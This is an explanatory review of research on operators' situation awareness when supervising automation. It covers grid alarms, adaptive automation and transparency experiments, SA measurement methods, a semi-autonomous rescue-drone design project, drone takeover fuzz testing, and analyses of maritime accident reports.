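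Grid controllers supervise equipment spread over a huge area and know its state almost entirely through sensors and alarms. In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning. The controllers did not realise this for more than an hour, while the utility lost several important power lines. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people, and a joint US-Canadian government task force named inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy as one of the causes.

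Rearranging the alarms would not have helped, because there were none. The controllers were out of the loop and could not tell whether the grid was quiet or the alarm system had failed. Bainbridge had warned 20 years earlier that someone has to notice when an alarm fails. One remedy is a signal that changes continually while the alarm system is working, such as a clock that the alarm software updates. It adds very little data, but someone still has to notice when it stops.

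### How much should the operator do?

The usual remedy for out-of-the-loop syndrome is to keep the operator actively involved. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people perform aircraft-like tasks at three levels of difficulty and, in another session, watch automation perform them. Participants' SAGAT scores were about half as high when they watched. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, however, students understood the situation better under full automation, so the benefit of involvement probably depends on the task.

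Under intermediate automation, the machine does some of the work and the person keeps part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris found that this preserved SA and helped people to recover from a failure. But students in Kaber and Endsley's study recovered poorly under batch processing, where they made every choice themselves, but in advance. The number of decisions an operator makes may therefore matter less than whether they keep her attention on what is happening now. A drone operator who assigns a stretch of river each time a drone becomes free has to look at the current state of the search. If she queues up an hour of stretches at the start, she makes just as many decisions but has little reason to look again.

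Adaptive automation changes the division of work between operator and computer as the operator's condition changes. The computer monitors signs such as her heart rate, eye movements or current tasks, estimates whether she has too much or too little to do, and takes over a task or gives one back. In principle this could prevent both overload and boredom, which a fixed division cannot do.

The estimate is hard to get right because bodily signals are noisy and differ between people. Even a correct estimate may not determine what the computer should do. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025; this is Tristan Endsley, not Mica) point out that a system might respond to declining SA by giving the operator more to do, to re-engage her. If her SA becomes critically low, however, the system may need to take tasks away before she makes a serious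 mistake. A small error in the estimate could therefore lead the system to add tasks when it should remove them, or remove them when it should add them.

Adaptive automation also adds a risk of mode error, because operators have to keep track of whether they or the computer is doing each task. A designer can reduce this risk by having the computer ask before it takes over, but the request interrupts an operator who, if the workload estimate is right, is already overloaded.

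### The Army's test of handoffs and transparency

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested both this choice and transparency (how much the automation shows about its state and reasons). At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators did four computer tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. The software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress, without bodily signals.

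When the workload estimate crossed a threshold, the software either suggested automating a task, which the aviator could accept or ignore (a voluntary handoff), or automated it without asking (a forced handoff). In the transparent condition, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds and let the aviator adjust some of the rules. In the opaque condition, the aviator saw only the switches showing which tasks were automated. Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations, with SAGAT freezes.

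| Average SAGAT score (maximum 1) | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs, averaging about 0.84 compared with 0.64. Part of this gain may come from one question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, since people can more easily remember a switch they pressed themselves. Perception was somewhat worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because the aviators had to spend time considering the suggestions.

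Vogl and colleagues concluded that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection, and recommended them as the default for Army aircraft. Their averages support only the claim about comprehension, which was 0.78 with opaque displays and 0.70 with transparent ones. Projection was more than twice as high with transparent displays, at 0.63 compared with 0.29. Mislabelled columns cannot explain the discrepancy, because swapping the labels would make the projection averages fit the conclusion but the comprehension averages contradict it.

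Their conclusion about workload has a similar problem. They wrote that transparency increased workload and made people worse at multitasking and at monitoring the warning lights. Yet the average score for multitasking efficiency was higher with the panel (0.80) than without it (0.63), and the monitoring score was also slightly higher. The researchers had reversed these scores for their analysis, so that a higher number meant more workload, and may have lost track of the direction when they interpreted the results. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed, ranging from 59.9 to 62.2 out of 100.

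The experiment therefore gives designers some reason to prefer voluntary handoffs but no good reason to hide information by default. It was also a narrow test of transparency, because the panel mostly showed aviators the computer's estimate of their workload and did not explain how the automation was managing the fuel or what it would do next. The projection scores also call for caution, since one question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying.

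The wider evidence is more favourable to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve SA and performance without adding to workload when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. The results varied with the task and how well designers had built the information into the main display. A line on the drone operator's map that shows where Drone 4 will go next takes almost no effort to read. A separate window explaining every turn in words would draw her attention from the video, and she might reasonably ignore it.

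### How well the tests work

A designer who has made these compromises needs to find out whether operators know more. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current method. Much of the evidence for SAGAT comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Mica Endsley.

Endsley compared SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which an experimenter asks questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. SPAM also records how long people take to answer, so an operator who hasn't memorised a fact but knows where to find it can still do well.

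| Endsley's comparison | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected an expected difference in SA | 85.5% of 152 | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with enough participants and separate scores for each level or question, the detection rate rose to 94%. SPAM's questions compete with the work, which may be why they sometimes disrupt it. People can also postpone a question until they are less busy, so the experimenter may measure their SA mainly when it is best.

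The detection rates show how often a test found the difference that researchers expected. This is not the same as accuracy, because a good test should find no difference when a new display does not help. Researchers are also more likely to publish studies that find a difference. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the rates are reasonable evidence that SAGAT can detect real changes and that SPAM is more likely to miss them.

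A SAGAT score also depends on the questions, which usually come from the goal-directed task analysis. This keeps them relevant, but if the analysts never realised that the operator needs to know which drones can reach a stretch of river, both the display and the test will omit that information. The operators could then score well and still send Drone 1. Realistic missions that end in success or failure can reveal such gaps, so designers should measure performance as well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between SA and task performance.

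Asking operators how aware they feel is much easier than running either test, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Endsley found a poor match between self-ratings and test scores in her 2020 meta-analysis, and she attributed it to the influence of confidence and workload on the ratings. A display that made operators confident without informing them could therefore get excellent ratings, which is one reason to treat the shovel operators' approval as preliminary.

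None of these methods suits a real emergency, so researchers have also tried to estimate SA from physiological signals. Festa and colleagues found that an engagement index calculated from the brain's electrical activity (EEG) predicted SAGAT scores, even after they controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen levels in the brain, measured using light, showed no correlation with SA.

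The EEG measures also distinguished active work from watching automation with 76% accuracy. The strength of this result depends on the mix of recordings, because with three active sessions for every session of watching, a program that always guessed "active" would be right 75% of the time.

Smith and colleagues tried to predict SA on a continuous scale. Their 31 participants did similar tasks for 24 minutes while wearing six kinds of sensor. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91 that was based on a goal-directed task analysis. The researchers judged the predictions by Q², which is 1 when predictions of unseen scores are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average. Predictions from eye-tracking and EEG together reached a Q² of 0.48 for overall SA, but only 0.16 to 0.32 for the separate levels.

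Even 0.48 may be too optimistic for a working control room. The researchers tested the program only on people whose other trials it had learned from. They also smoothed the scores by averaging each with its neighbours, so a score held back for testing could share some of its answers with scores used for training. Smith and colleagues warned that their simpler models, which reached 0.36, might not yet be useful for real-time intervention. For now, such estimates are better suited to comparing designs in a laboratory than to deciding when a computer should take control of a drone from its operator.

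## Rescue drones: using the demons to find failures before deployment

In 2019, researchers at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and firefighters from nearby South Bend used the demons to look for problems in DroneResponse before any rescuer had used it. The system was meant to let a few people supervise several semi-autonomous drones in emergencies such as river rescues. The fire department already had drones, but its pilots flew them by hand.

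The project is a useful test of the list because the researchers wrote down in 2020 what they expected to go wrong and kept reporting on the system until 2026. Their later flights and experiments show which of those problems occurred and which failures they had not foreseen.

### Teaching firefighters about the demons

Fifteen emergency responders and ten researchers took part in the design work. The researchers wanted the firefighters to criticise the design as well as describe their jobs. But a firefighter who finds an alert confusing may not be able to say why, so Agrawal and colleagues made a set of illustrated SA cards, each explaining one demon.

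The researchers simplified some of the demons' names. The card for misplaced salience, for example, was titled "Misplaced Warnings" and showed a low-battery alert that could have belonged to either of two drones. After presenting each card, the researchers asked the firefighters where the problem might arise in a rescue and whether they had encountered it in their current drone software.

The cards covered six of Endsley's eight demons and three that the researchers added. The team left out complexity creep because the new system had few features, although complexity creep is easiest to prevent at that stage. They also left out WAFOS (workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors) because the emergencies they were studying were fairly short. Fatigue may matter less in a short mission, but workload and anxiety can be severe within minutes, and after a later flight, leaving out WAFOS looked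 like a mistake.

### From use case to scenario

The researchers started from a use case, a step-by-step account of how people and a system reach a goal, including what can go wrong. In the river-rescue use case, drones take off and search the water. When a drone detects a likely victim, it raises an alert and switches itself from searching to tracking. A commander then checks the video and confirms the sighting.

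A use case contains far more possible sequences of events than anyone can test. Agrawal and colleagues therefore wrote six rules for choosing which situations to test, and linked most of the rules to particular demons.

| Choose a situation in which... | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| A person has to make a decision | Any of the demons except enigmatic autonomy |
| A drone makes a major change of mode by itself | Enigmatic autonomy |
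| A person has to predict what will happen next | Poor projection (Level 3 SA) |
| Handheld and on-screen controls have to work together | Mismatched controls |
| Something foreseeable goes wrong, such as lost contact | Communication failure |
| An ordinary activity continues for a long time | Misplaced salience |

They also varied the scenarios. Several events at once could reveal data overload, and a change in light or weather could reveal an errant mental model.

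The first rule covers almost every demon, so it gives little guidance about what to look for. The last rule seems to match long, ordinary flights with the wrong demon. The researchers linked these flights to misplaced salience, but they are when an operator is most likely to fall out of the loop.

They used the rules to write five scenarios:

- **Victim identification:** A drone spots a likely victim, abandons its search and starts tracking. In a variant, it rejects the object and flies on.
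- **Lost communication:** The system loses contact with a drone that has left the search area, or with one that is still inside it.
- **Battery replacement:** A drone with a low battery flies home while another takes off to replace it. In a variant, a drone comes home by mistake with more than 80% of its charge.
- **Manual takeover:** An alarm reports a fault in the red drone. The operator picks up the red controller, but someone has labelled it wrongly and it flies the blue drone.
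- **Multiple alarms:** A drone finds a possible victim just as another reports a low battery and the system loses track of a rescuer.

The researchers walked the firefighters through the scenarios with simulated drones and asked three main questions. "What is happening?" tested perception and comprehension. "What do you want to be able to do?" required the firefighters to think ahead. The third question was whether they saw any of the demons in the scenario. The researchers sometimes asked this indirectly. For example, they asked whether rain would change what the firefighters did, to find out whether the firefighters expected the drones to see equally well in all weather.

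The multiple-alarms scenario shows how a demon could lead to a design change. To test for data overload, the researchers set off three alarms at once. The firefighters first said that they could prioritise the alarms themselves, but then asked for two colours, with bright red for victims so that they would see those alarms first. The researchers added this to the next prototype. If they had only asked whether the alarms were acceptable, they might have stopped at the first answer.

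The new colours could also create misplaced salience, because the firefighters had ranked alarms by their importance to the mission's purpose, which does not always match their urgency. A drone about to fall on the rescue boat may need attention sooner than a possible victim, but its alarm would now be less conspicuous.

### What the firefighters found

The firefighters wanted attentional tunneling. The first design kept every drone's status and a small video from each in view, but the firefighters insisted that they would look only at the victim. "When we find a victim we don't care about anything else," one said. They asked for a full-screen video, and the researchers gave each possible sighting its own tab, marked with the probability that it was a real victim.

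Someone still had to watch the other drones, so the team created a separate role for a technical operator who would do nothing else. This is better than forcing a status panel on a commander who intends to ignore it. It also makes the commander's concentration less likely to count as tunneling by Wickens's definition, because the commander neglects much less if a colleague is watching the drones. But it requires an extra person, who must be able to interrupt the commander when a drone is in trouble.

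Out-of-the-loop syndrome was much harder to study. In one scenario, a drone flew off the edge of the map. The firefighters noticed it was flying away and then stopped monitoring it, although its status was still on the screen. One firefighter said afterwards, "we did not know what was happening". The researchers added alarms and made the technical operator responsible for runaway drones.

They found only that example, which is little evidence of how often the problem would occur in a rescue. The firefighters were in a design meeting, and a researcher's repeated questions about what is happening bring people back into the loop. Agrawal and colleagues recognised that the demon was unlikely to appear at this stage, so they postponed the evaluation until they could test the system outdoors with real drones, noisy fire engines and people playing victims in the water.

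The sessions produced more specific changes for the other demons.

| Demon | What the firefighters said or did | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced salience | They did not understand a blinking timer beside a drone that had lost contact | Keep the timer, which they accepted once they knew its meaning |
| Data overload | They reported no overload, but found constantly changing coordinates distracting | Show coordinates only on request |
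| Errant mental model | They asked whether image recognition would work in infrared | Display wind, darkness and poor visibility |
| Requisite memory trap | One asked "where is home?" when a drone flew back | Mark each drone's home on the map |
| Mismatched controls | They suggested permanently coloured controllers | Match the colours of drone, controller and screen |
| Communication failure | They wanted less radio traffic | Send a confirmed victim's position to the rescue boat |
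| Enigmatic autonomy | One asked why a drone was flying where it was | Explain what each drone has permission to do |

The question about infrared is especially good because the firefighter had realised that software trained on ordinary pictures might not recognise a victim in thermal ones. The lack of complaints about data overload is less informative, because simulated drones on a screen leave out the radio calls and physical danger of a real incident. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) describes how a University of Zurich team tested two drones in real firefighting exercises. Firefighters found the visual signals adequate but reported information overload from the audio.

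### Did the cards help?

Agrawal and colleagues went through their notes from three design sessions and counted the firefighters' design contributions, which included new ideas, new requirements and reasons for keeping an existing feature. They also counted references to SA concepts. Both counts rose after they introduced the cards.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA cards | No | Yes | Yes |
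| Prototype | Paper | Working software | Working software |
| People from the fire department | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Design contributions | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| References to SA concepts | 4 | 19 | 29 |

The cards may have caused some of the increase, but too much else changed between sessions to be sure. In the second session, the firefighters also saw working software for the first time and walked through scenarios written to provoke discussion of the demons. The third session had eight firefighters instead of two, and the project was more familiar by then, but the larger group made only one more contribution than the two had in the second.

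The counting method also favoured the later sessions. The researchers counted mentions of colours, flashing elements and alarms as signs of misplaced salience, but people looking at a working screen will mention these whether or not they have seen a card. References per contribution hardly changed between the first two sessions (4.0 and 3.8), then rose to 4.8 in the third.

A fair test of the cards would give similar groups the same prototype and scenarios, but show the cards to only half the groups. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the need for controlled studies. For now, the best evidence for the cards is the firefighters' opinion. Seven of eight agreed that the cards helped them describe their ideas, five of them strongly. Seven also agreed that the cards helped them evaluate the design, but only three strongly.

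### Three more demons

The first added demon is a mismatch between physical and graphical controls, which the researchers had already seen cause a crash. Before one flight, an operator left the throttle on a handheld controller fully down. This had no effect while software was flying the drone, but when the operator took over, the drone responded to the throttle, fell 30 metres and broke. A free fall from that height takes about two and a half seconds, which leaves little time to work out what is wrong.

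This is largely a mode error, since the same throttle position did nothing in one mode and cut the power in the other. It can also be a memory trap if the operator has to remember how she left a controller she hasn't touched for half an hour. Even if it isn't a new psychological problem, it belongs on a checklist for drones because a designer who examines only the screen would miss it.

Cleland-Huang and Agrawal (2020) give another example in *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*. "Forward" on a controller means the direction the drone is facing, which a pilot on the ground may be unable to see. They suggest the drone could turn to face the same way as the pilot before handing over control.

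The second addition, communication failure, covers breakdowns between people, between drones, and between people and drones. It has the best claim to be new, because none of the original eight demons deals directly with information that never arrives. Endsley's theory already covered this problem, though, since her 1995 taxonomy includes unavailable data among the Level 1 errors.

It is also very broad, covering both dead radios, which need a backup, and ambiguous messages, which need a clearer form. Agrawal worked on ambiguous messages in his dissertation and in a later project. In *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024), Nalamothu, Sontha and colleagues consulted five senior police officers. One officer pointed out that a location is hard to identify when several buildings have similar names. The researchers built a system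 in which someone watching a drone's video marks a point, and an officer on the ground sees a marker there through a headset.

The calculated position was off by an average of 1.3 metres when the drone was at 10 metres and 2.9 metres when it was at 30. That is accurate enough to find a person in a field, but perhaps not to choose between two adjacent doors. The system makes messages clearer, but the headset receives its markers over Wi-Fi, so a lost connection can still interrupt them.

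Enigmatic autonomy, the third addition, occurs when people cannot tell why a machine is acting as it is or what it is allowed to do. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a case that came from discussions with the US Navy. A drone normally flies home when its battery is low. If it has found someone who has fallen overboard and no other help is near, it could instead stay until its power runs out, land on the water and act as a beacon. An operator who did not know about this exception would think the drone had failed and might order it home.

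Endsley's errant mental model already covers this operator's mistake, but the new name emphasizes permissions, which can change during a flight. An operator may understand the drone's usual rules and still not know that a colleague has just forbidden it to track people without approval. A designer could easily overlook such out-of-date knowledge, even though Endsley's demon includes it.

### Explaining what the drones are doing

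Having each drone explain its decisions can reduce enigmatic autonomy, but explanations from several drones can cause data overload. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang examined this conflict in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They first showed recorded missions to 26 students, 83% of whom could not understand or check everything when several events happened at once.

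The researchers then shortened the explanations. A label beside each drone on the map now showed an event and the drone's response to it, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box with pictures and reasons appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

The researchers tested the new design with crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and seven experts, including drone pilots and developers. They report results from 78 workers, but they also report that 109 passed the screening test and that 34 responses were discarded, which would leave 75. Each worker watched one of five videos, each about 90 seconds long, and the experts watched all five.

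| Video | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drone mistook an object for a person and tracked it | One drone |
| 2 | A drone correctly detected mist | One drone, brief |
| 3 | One drone found a person and another falsely reported mist | Two drones, brief |
| 4 | The same two kinds of event as in video 3 | Two drones, detailed |
| 5 | One drone changed its route and another needed manual control | Two drones |

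Sixty-four percent of workers who got brief explanations understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% of those who got detailed ones. The researchers concluded that the added detail had made people less aware of the situation.

The difference is less convincing because so few people watched each video. The study does not give the group sizes, but its percentages are consistent with about 17 workers for the brief version and 23 for the detailed one. In that case, 11 people in each group understood both events. If explanation length had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Brief explanations did not make the task feel easier either, since the median workload scores were 86.0 and 84.5.

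The advice to be brief is still sensible. Only about 20% of workers in videos 3 and 4 said they had looked at the video from both drones, and many complained that things happened too fast. A short label on the map also fits the wider evidence that transparency works best as part of the main display.

Basing the explanation's level of detail on the drone's confidence is riskier. In video 3, the drone was confident about mist that did not exist, so the design left out the detailed explanation. Omitting detail saves the operator time when the drone is right, but it also removes evidence that might reveal the mistake when the drone is confidently wrong.

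### Did explanations make people too trusting?

Five of the seven experts believed the drone's false detection of a person in video 1. Crowd workers correctly answered an average of 23% of questions about the mission in that video, compared with 62.5% in video 2, where the drone was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had increased automation bias.

The experiment cannot show whether explanations made people more trusting, because every video contained them. Testing this would have required a second group to watch the same false detection without an explanation. Five of seven experts might still have believed the drone, or all seven might have.

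Some people may also have had too little evidence to reject the detection. Fifteen of the crowd workers' comments were about trouble recognising objects in the drones' video, and ten of these came from people who watched video 1. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred shape is a person has some reason to accept the software's answer. This differs from ignoring a clear picture of something else, and sharper video might solve it.

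The finding about the experts is worrying whatever the cause, because a rescue team that relies on an experienced person to catch false detections may catch few of them. But the study gives no reason to think that removing the explanations would help. The researchers recommend using explanations to encourage people to check the video when the drone is unsure.

Video 5 had a more encouraging result. The drone that needed help displayed a blinking controller and a request for manual control, and six of the seven experts noticed the fault and said they would take over. However, they were only watching a recording, and landing a damaged drone would be much harder than saying they would take over.

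### The throttle again

In spring 2023, a real drone had almost the opposite accident to the 30-metre fall. It crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary around its permitted area, and switched to a mode in which it responded to the handheld controller. The pilot had left the controller's throttle slightly too high. The drone flew off its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) report in *HIFuzz* that the pilot had also not set what the drone should do at the geofence, and that the pilot lost track of where the drone was going and acted too late. They considered it short-sighted to blame the pilot. The paper hides the system's name from reviewers, but it comes from the same group, so the system is almost certainly DroneResponse.

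The 2020 paper had recommended preventing a drone from taking off until its handheld controls were in the right position. That could not have solved the problem by itself, because the autopilot software required the throttle to be fully down to start the motors, but a pilot who took over in flight needed it in the middle. As a workaround, the team had pilots move the throttle during take-off. They nearly always remembered, but they often set it slightly wrong when several drones were taking off.

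Chambers and colleagues used fuzz testing to look for other problems of this kind. In ordinary fuzz testing, a program feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Here the inputs were human actions, such as changing mode or moving the throttle at an awkward moment. The tests had three stages:

1. A program played the part of the pilot in 700 simulated flights, chosen from about 160,000 possible combinations of actions and conditions.
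2. The researchers picked 29 of these flights, and two of them repeated the actions in the simulator with a real handheld controller.
3. After correcting a problem and checking that the test was safe, they tried it with a real drone.

Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 flights in the second stage to be problematic. The researchers had chosen abnormal results and borderline cases for this stage, so the proportion doesn't show how often ordinary flights would go wrong. The reviewers disagreed at first about 12 of the flights, which suggests that it can be hard to say what a drone should have done.

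Wrong stick positions on the controller caused trouble in five flights. The researchers matched each type of failure to the demons and linked this one to mismatched controls and WAFOS, which the South Bend sessions had left out. Even if a mission was short, take-off was its most stressful part. Based on this diagnosis, the team changed the take-off routine to let the throttle start in the middle and designed a warning for a throttle in the wrong place. Another reminder would not have helped much, since the pilots already knew what to do. A field test confirmed that the changes fixed the problem.

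### Which predictions came true?

Several problems that Agrawal and colleagues expected in 2020 appeared in later work.

| Expected problem | Later evidence | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld controls are in the wrong position at a takeover | The 2023 flight and five of the 29 selected tests | Strong, but an earlier crash had already revealed the problem |
| The operator loses track of a drone that leaves its route | The pilot in 2023 did so and acted late | Good, but from one flight |
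| People do not understand a drone's change of mode | Testers lost track after changes without a notification | Good, but in a simulator |
| Several drones produce too much information | Students, crowd workers and experts missed simultaneous events | Good for recorded missions |
| People misjudge what image recognition can do | Five of seven experts accepted a false detection | Partial, because the video may have been unclear |
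| The commander concentrates only on a victim | Neither the 2021 study nor the fuzz tests examined a commander doing this | Unknown |

These matches are better evidence than explanations made in hindsight, but they are still fairly easy to achieve because the demons are broad and the same research group classified the failures. Predicting that someone will eventually misunderstand a mode change is also much less useful than knowing which change will cause trouble.

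The manual-takeover scenario correctly identified the transfer of control as dangerous, but the firefighters considered a controller linked to the wrong drone. The fuzz tests showed that the drone's software could ignore a command from the right controller, which the researchers had not anticipated. In three simulated flights, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, another flew back to its starting point, and the third counteracted the pilot's commands and crashed. Chambers and colleagues compared this conflict to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

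### When the pilot is right and the drone does not respond

By 2025, the project had progressed from prototypes to public demonstrations. *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios*, by Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, reports a public display of search and rescue by several drones, and a search for a seven-foot aircraft lost in a cornfield. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) cites a search-and-rescue demonstration at a quarry. A successful demonstration shows that the drones can do the task, but not how well their operators understand them or whether the operators could take over.

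Pilots sometimes have to take over, as one did in August 2023 when a drone with an incorrect altitude reading flew towards a point alarmingly close to the ground. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DroneResponse would obey the pilot in such cases. The test program, SaFUZZ, waited until a simulated drone reached a chosen stage of flight, sent a command after a varying delay and checked the response. Some tests added wind, satellite positioning errors or a geofence.

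SaFUZZ ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 failed. There were 11 types of failure. Three were mistakes in the rules SaFUZZ used to judge the flights, and eight were real faults, including one in the autopilot software that DroneResponse relies on. The developers had found only one of the eight in the previous 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The comparison somewhat favors SaFUZZ, because it looked only for this kind of fault while the developers were also building new features, but ordinary testing is still likely to miss faults that go unnoticed through hundreds of flights.

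One of the faults affected take-off. If the pilot tried to take control within the first second, the command failed in all 20 simulated runs. Between one and five seconds it failed in 65% of runs, and after five seconds it always worked. The team had not known that the software could accept the command only after the autopilot had changed from its initial take-off mode to its autonomous flight mode.

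The researchers then tried six of the faults with a real drone and reproduced four. The drone did not respond to the pilot during take-off, just as in the simulator. In another test it switched back and forth between landing and autonomous flight, and nearly crashed before the pilot recovered it. The two faults that did not recur both involved geofences, which the simulator seems to have represented poorly. Simulation can also miss real faults. An earlier one had spoiled about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in the simulator.

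The demons can't explain the take-off fault. A pilot might know exactly where the drone is, what mode it is in and what it will do next, choose the right switch, and still have no control. A message that the drone had not responded to the switch would improve her SA, but she would have only a few seconds to use it. The firefighters were also unlikely to find the fault by discussing the cards, because it appeared only when someone changed the mode in the first five seconds of a flight.

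## Are the demons real and separate causes?

Endsley's list could be wrong if some of the demons seldom contribute to accidents, or if several of them are different names for one cause. Critics of situation awareness go further and doubt that a lack of it can cause anything.

### Counting demons in ship accidents

In *Demon Hunt*, Stratmann and Boll (2016) looked for all eight demons in accidents at sea. They collected 1,376 reports covering 1987 to 2015 from British, American, Canadian and Australian authorities, and analysed the 535 from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch.

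The researchers drew up keywords for each demon from Endsley's descriptions, added synonyms and combined the keywords into search queries. They used a program to search the reports, then read each matching sentence and discarded false matches, such as those where "fatigue" meant wear in a machine part.

Stratmann and Boll found that the most common demons were WAFOS (mostly fatigue), errant mental models and attentional tunneling. They found no accidents caused by the requisite memory trap, misplaced salience or complexity creep. Some accidents involved poor SA for reasons that matched none of the eight demons, such as bad trip planning.

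The three zeros are not very informative because Stratmann and Boll could not build a specific query for any of those demons and had to use a more general one. Keywords for complexity creep kept returning cases of errant mental models. Keywords for misplaced salience were useless because investigators often write that they wish to "draw the attention" of owners and crews to a recommendation. If a search would probably find nothing whether or not a demon was present, finding nothing is not evidence that the demon was absent or that it matters. Stratmann and Boll still thought that all three demons exist, but they had to rely on the theory because they found no examples in the reports.

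The ranking also depends on what investigators write down. An investigator can work out from a duty roster how long an officer had been awake. To find a memory trap, the investigator would have to ask what the officer had been trying to remember, and the officer may no longer know.

Stratmann and Boll measured the precision of their queries (the share of results that were genuine) but not the recall (the share of genuine cases that the queries found). Suppose fatigue and tunneling each contributed to 100 accidents, and the queries found 80 of the fatigue cases and 20 of the tunneling cases. Fatigue would look four times as common as tunneling, even if every result was genuine.

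As a rough check on their search, Stratmann and Boll estimated how many accidents involving poor SA they should have found. Earlier studies had attributed 80–85% of maritime accidents to human error, and about 71% of those to poor SA, which implies that 300 to 321 of the 535 accidents involved poor SA. They took the comparison as a sign that their search had gone well, but called it a weak check. Even if the total was right, it could include too many cases of one demon and too few of another.

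Even a perfect count of accidents involving tired officers would not show that fatigue causes accidents. If 30% of officers in accidents were tired, but so were 30% of officers on voyages that ended safely, tired officers would be no more likely than rested ones to have an accident. Experiments are better evidence of fatigue's harm because they compare tired people with rested people.

### Newer studies find different demons

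*The Role of the ECDIS on the Development of Situational Awareness* (Baric, Grbić and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 groundings between 2008 and 2019 that involved a ship's electronic chart display, which shows the ship's position and route and can sound an alarm if the ship approaches shallow water. The researchers identified a demon for each accident. Complexity creep, which Stratmann and Boll could not find, was the most common, at 40%. Errant mental models were also prominent, but data overload did not appear.

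Some of the difference is expected, because accidents that involve a complicated display are more likely to involve complexity. But Baric and colleagues also had to make debatable choices. In 16 of the 25 cases, the main problem they recorded was that someone had switched off an alarm for shallow water or for leaving the route. They treated unused safety functions as a sign of complexity creep. An officer might switch off an alarm because he doesn't understand it, but he might also do so because it keeps sounding for no good reason, which points to misplaced salience, or because several alarms are sounding at once and he can't think, which points to data overload. Baric and colleagues also warn that multiple alarms near a port may disturb a crew more than they help.

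*Degraded situation awareness in a robotic workspace*, a study of industrial robots, found five of the eight demons in 45 accidents. Errant mental models and out-of-the-loop syndrome affected operators' SA the most. Errant mental models are therefore prominent in all three studies. This could be a real pattern, or it could arise because an investigator can attribute almost any mistake to a wrong belief.

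All three studies also concluded that most failures occurred at perception, as Jones and Endsley had found in aviation, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When an accident had several causes, Baric and colleagues counted only the one at the lowest level, so they classified every accident that involved a perception failure under perception. Stratmann and Boll wrote that their most frequent demons all affect perception, but their own list assigns errant mental models to comprehension and projection.

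In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) analysed 30 British grounding reports without starting from the demons. They divided the reports into 569 decision points, moments when someone's action or inaction affected the ship's safety. For each one, they recorded whether factors such as fatigue, an ignored alarm or a delayed decision were present. They then used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of factors that tend to vary together.

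Two combinations accounted for about 63% of the variation. In "passive navigation", one person kept watch alone, relied too much on automation, did not use the available information and left out important decisions. In "overloaded navigation", the crew had too much to do, communicated badly and acted late, and junior officers found it hard to challenge senior ones. The first resembles out-of-the-loop syndrome, and the second combines data overload and WAFOS with teamwork problems that are not on Endsley's list.

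This evidence doesn't establish that two causes could replace the eight. Kaci and Sharma classified decisions as omitted or delayed, among other things, and a decision is rarely both, so their coding made the analysis more likely to separate the two. The 569 decision points also came from only 30 accidents, and many described the same crew on the same voyage. Even causes that usually occur together can be different causes. Night and fatigue often coincide at sea, for example, but a brighter light on a buoy helps with darkness and not with fatigue.

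### Telling the demons apart

Researchers find it hard to classify accidents partly because the demons are different kinds of things. Some are features of a display, some are properties of a whole system, and some are states of a person. The table shows how someone might check for each demon without first knowing whether the operator's SA had failed.

| Demon | What kind of thing it is | An independent check |
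|---|---|---|
| Misplaced salience | Feature of a display | Compare how conspicuous each signal is with how urgent it is |
| Requisite memory trap | Feature of a display or procedure | Count what the operator has to remember |
| Complexity creep | Property of a system | Count the modes and their interactions |
| Data overload | Mismatch between a system and a person | Compare the rate of new data with how fast people can read it |
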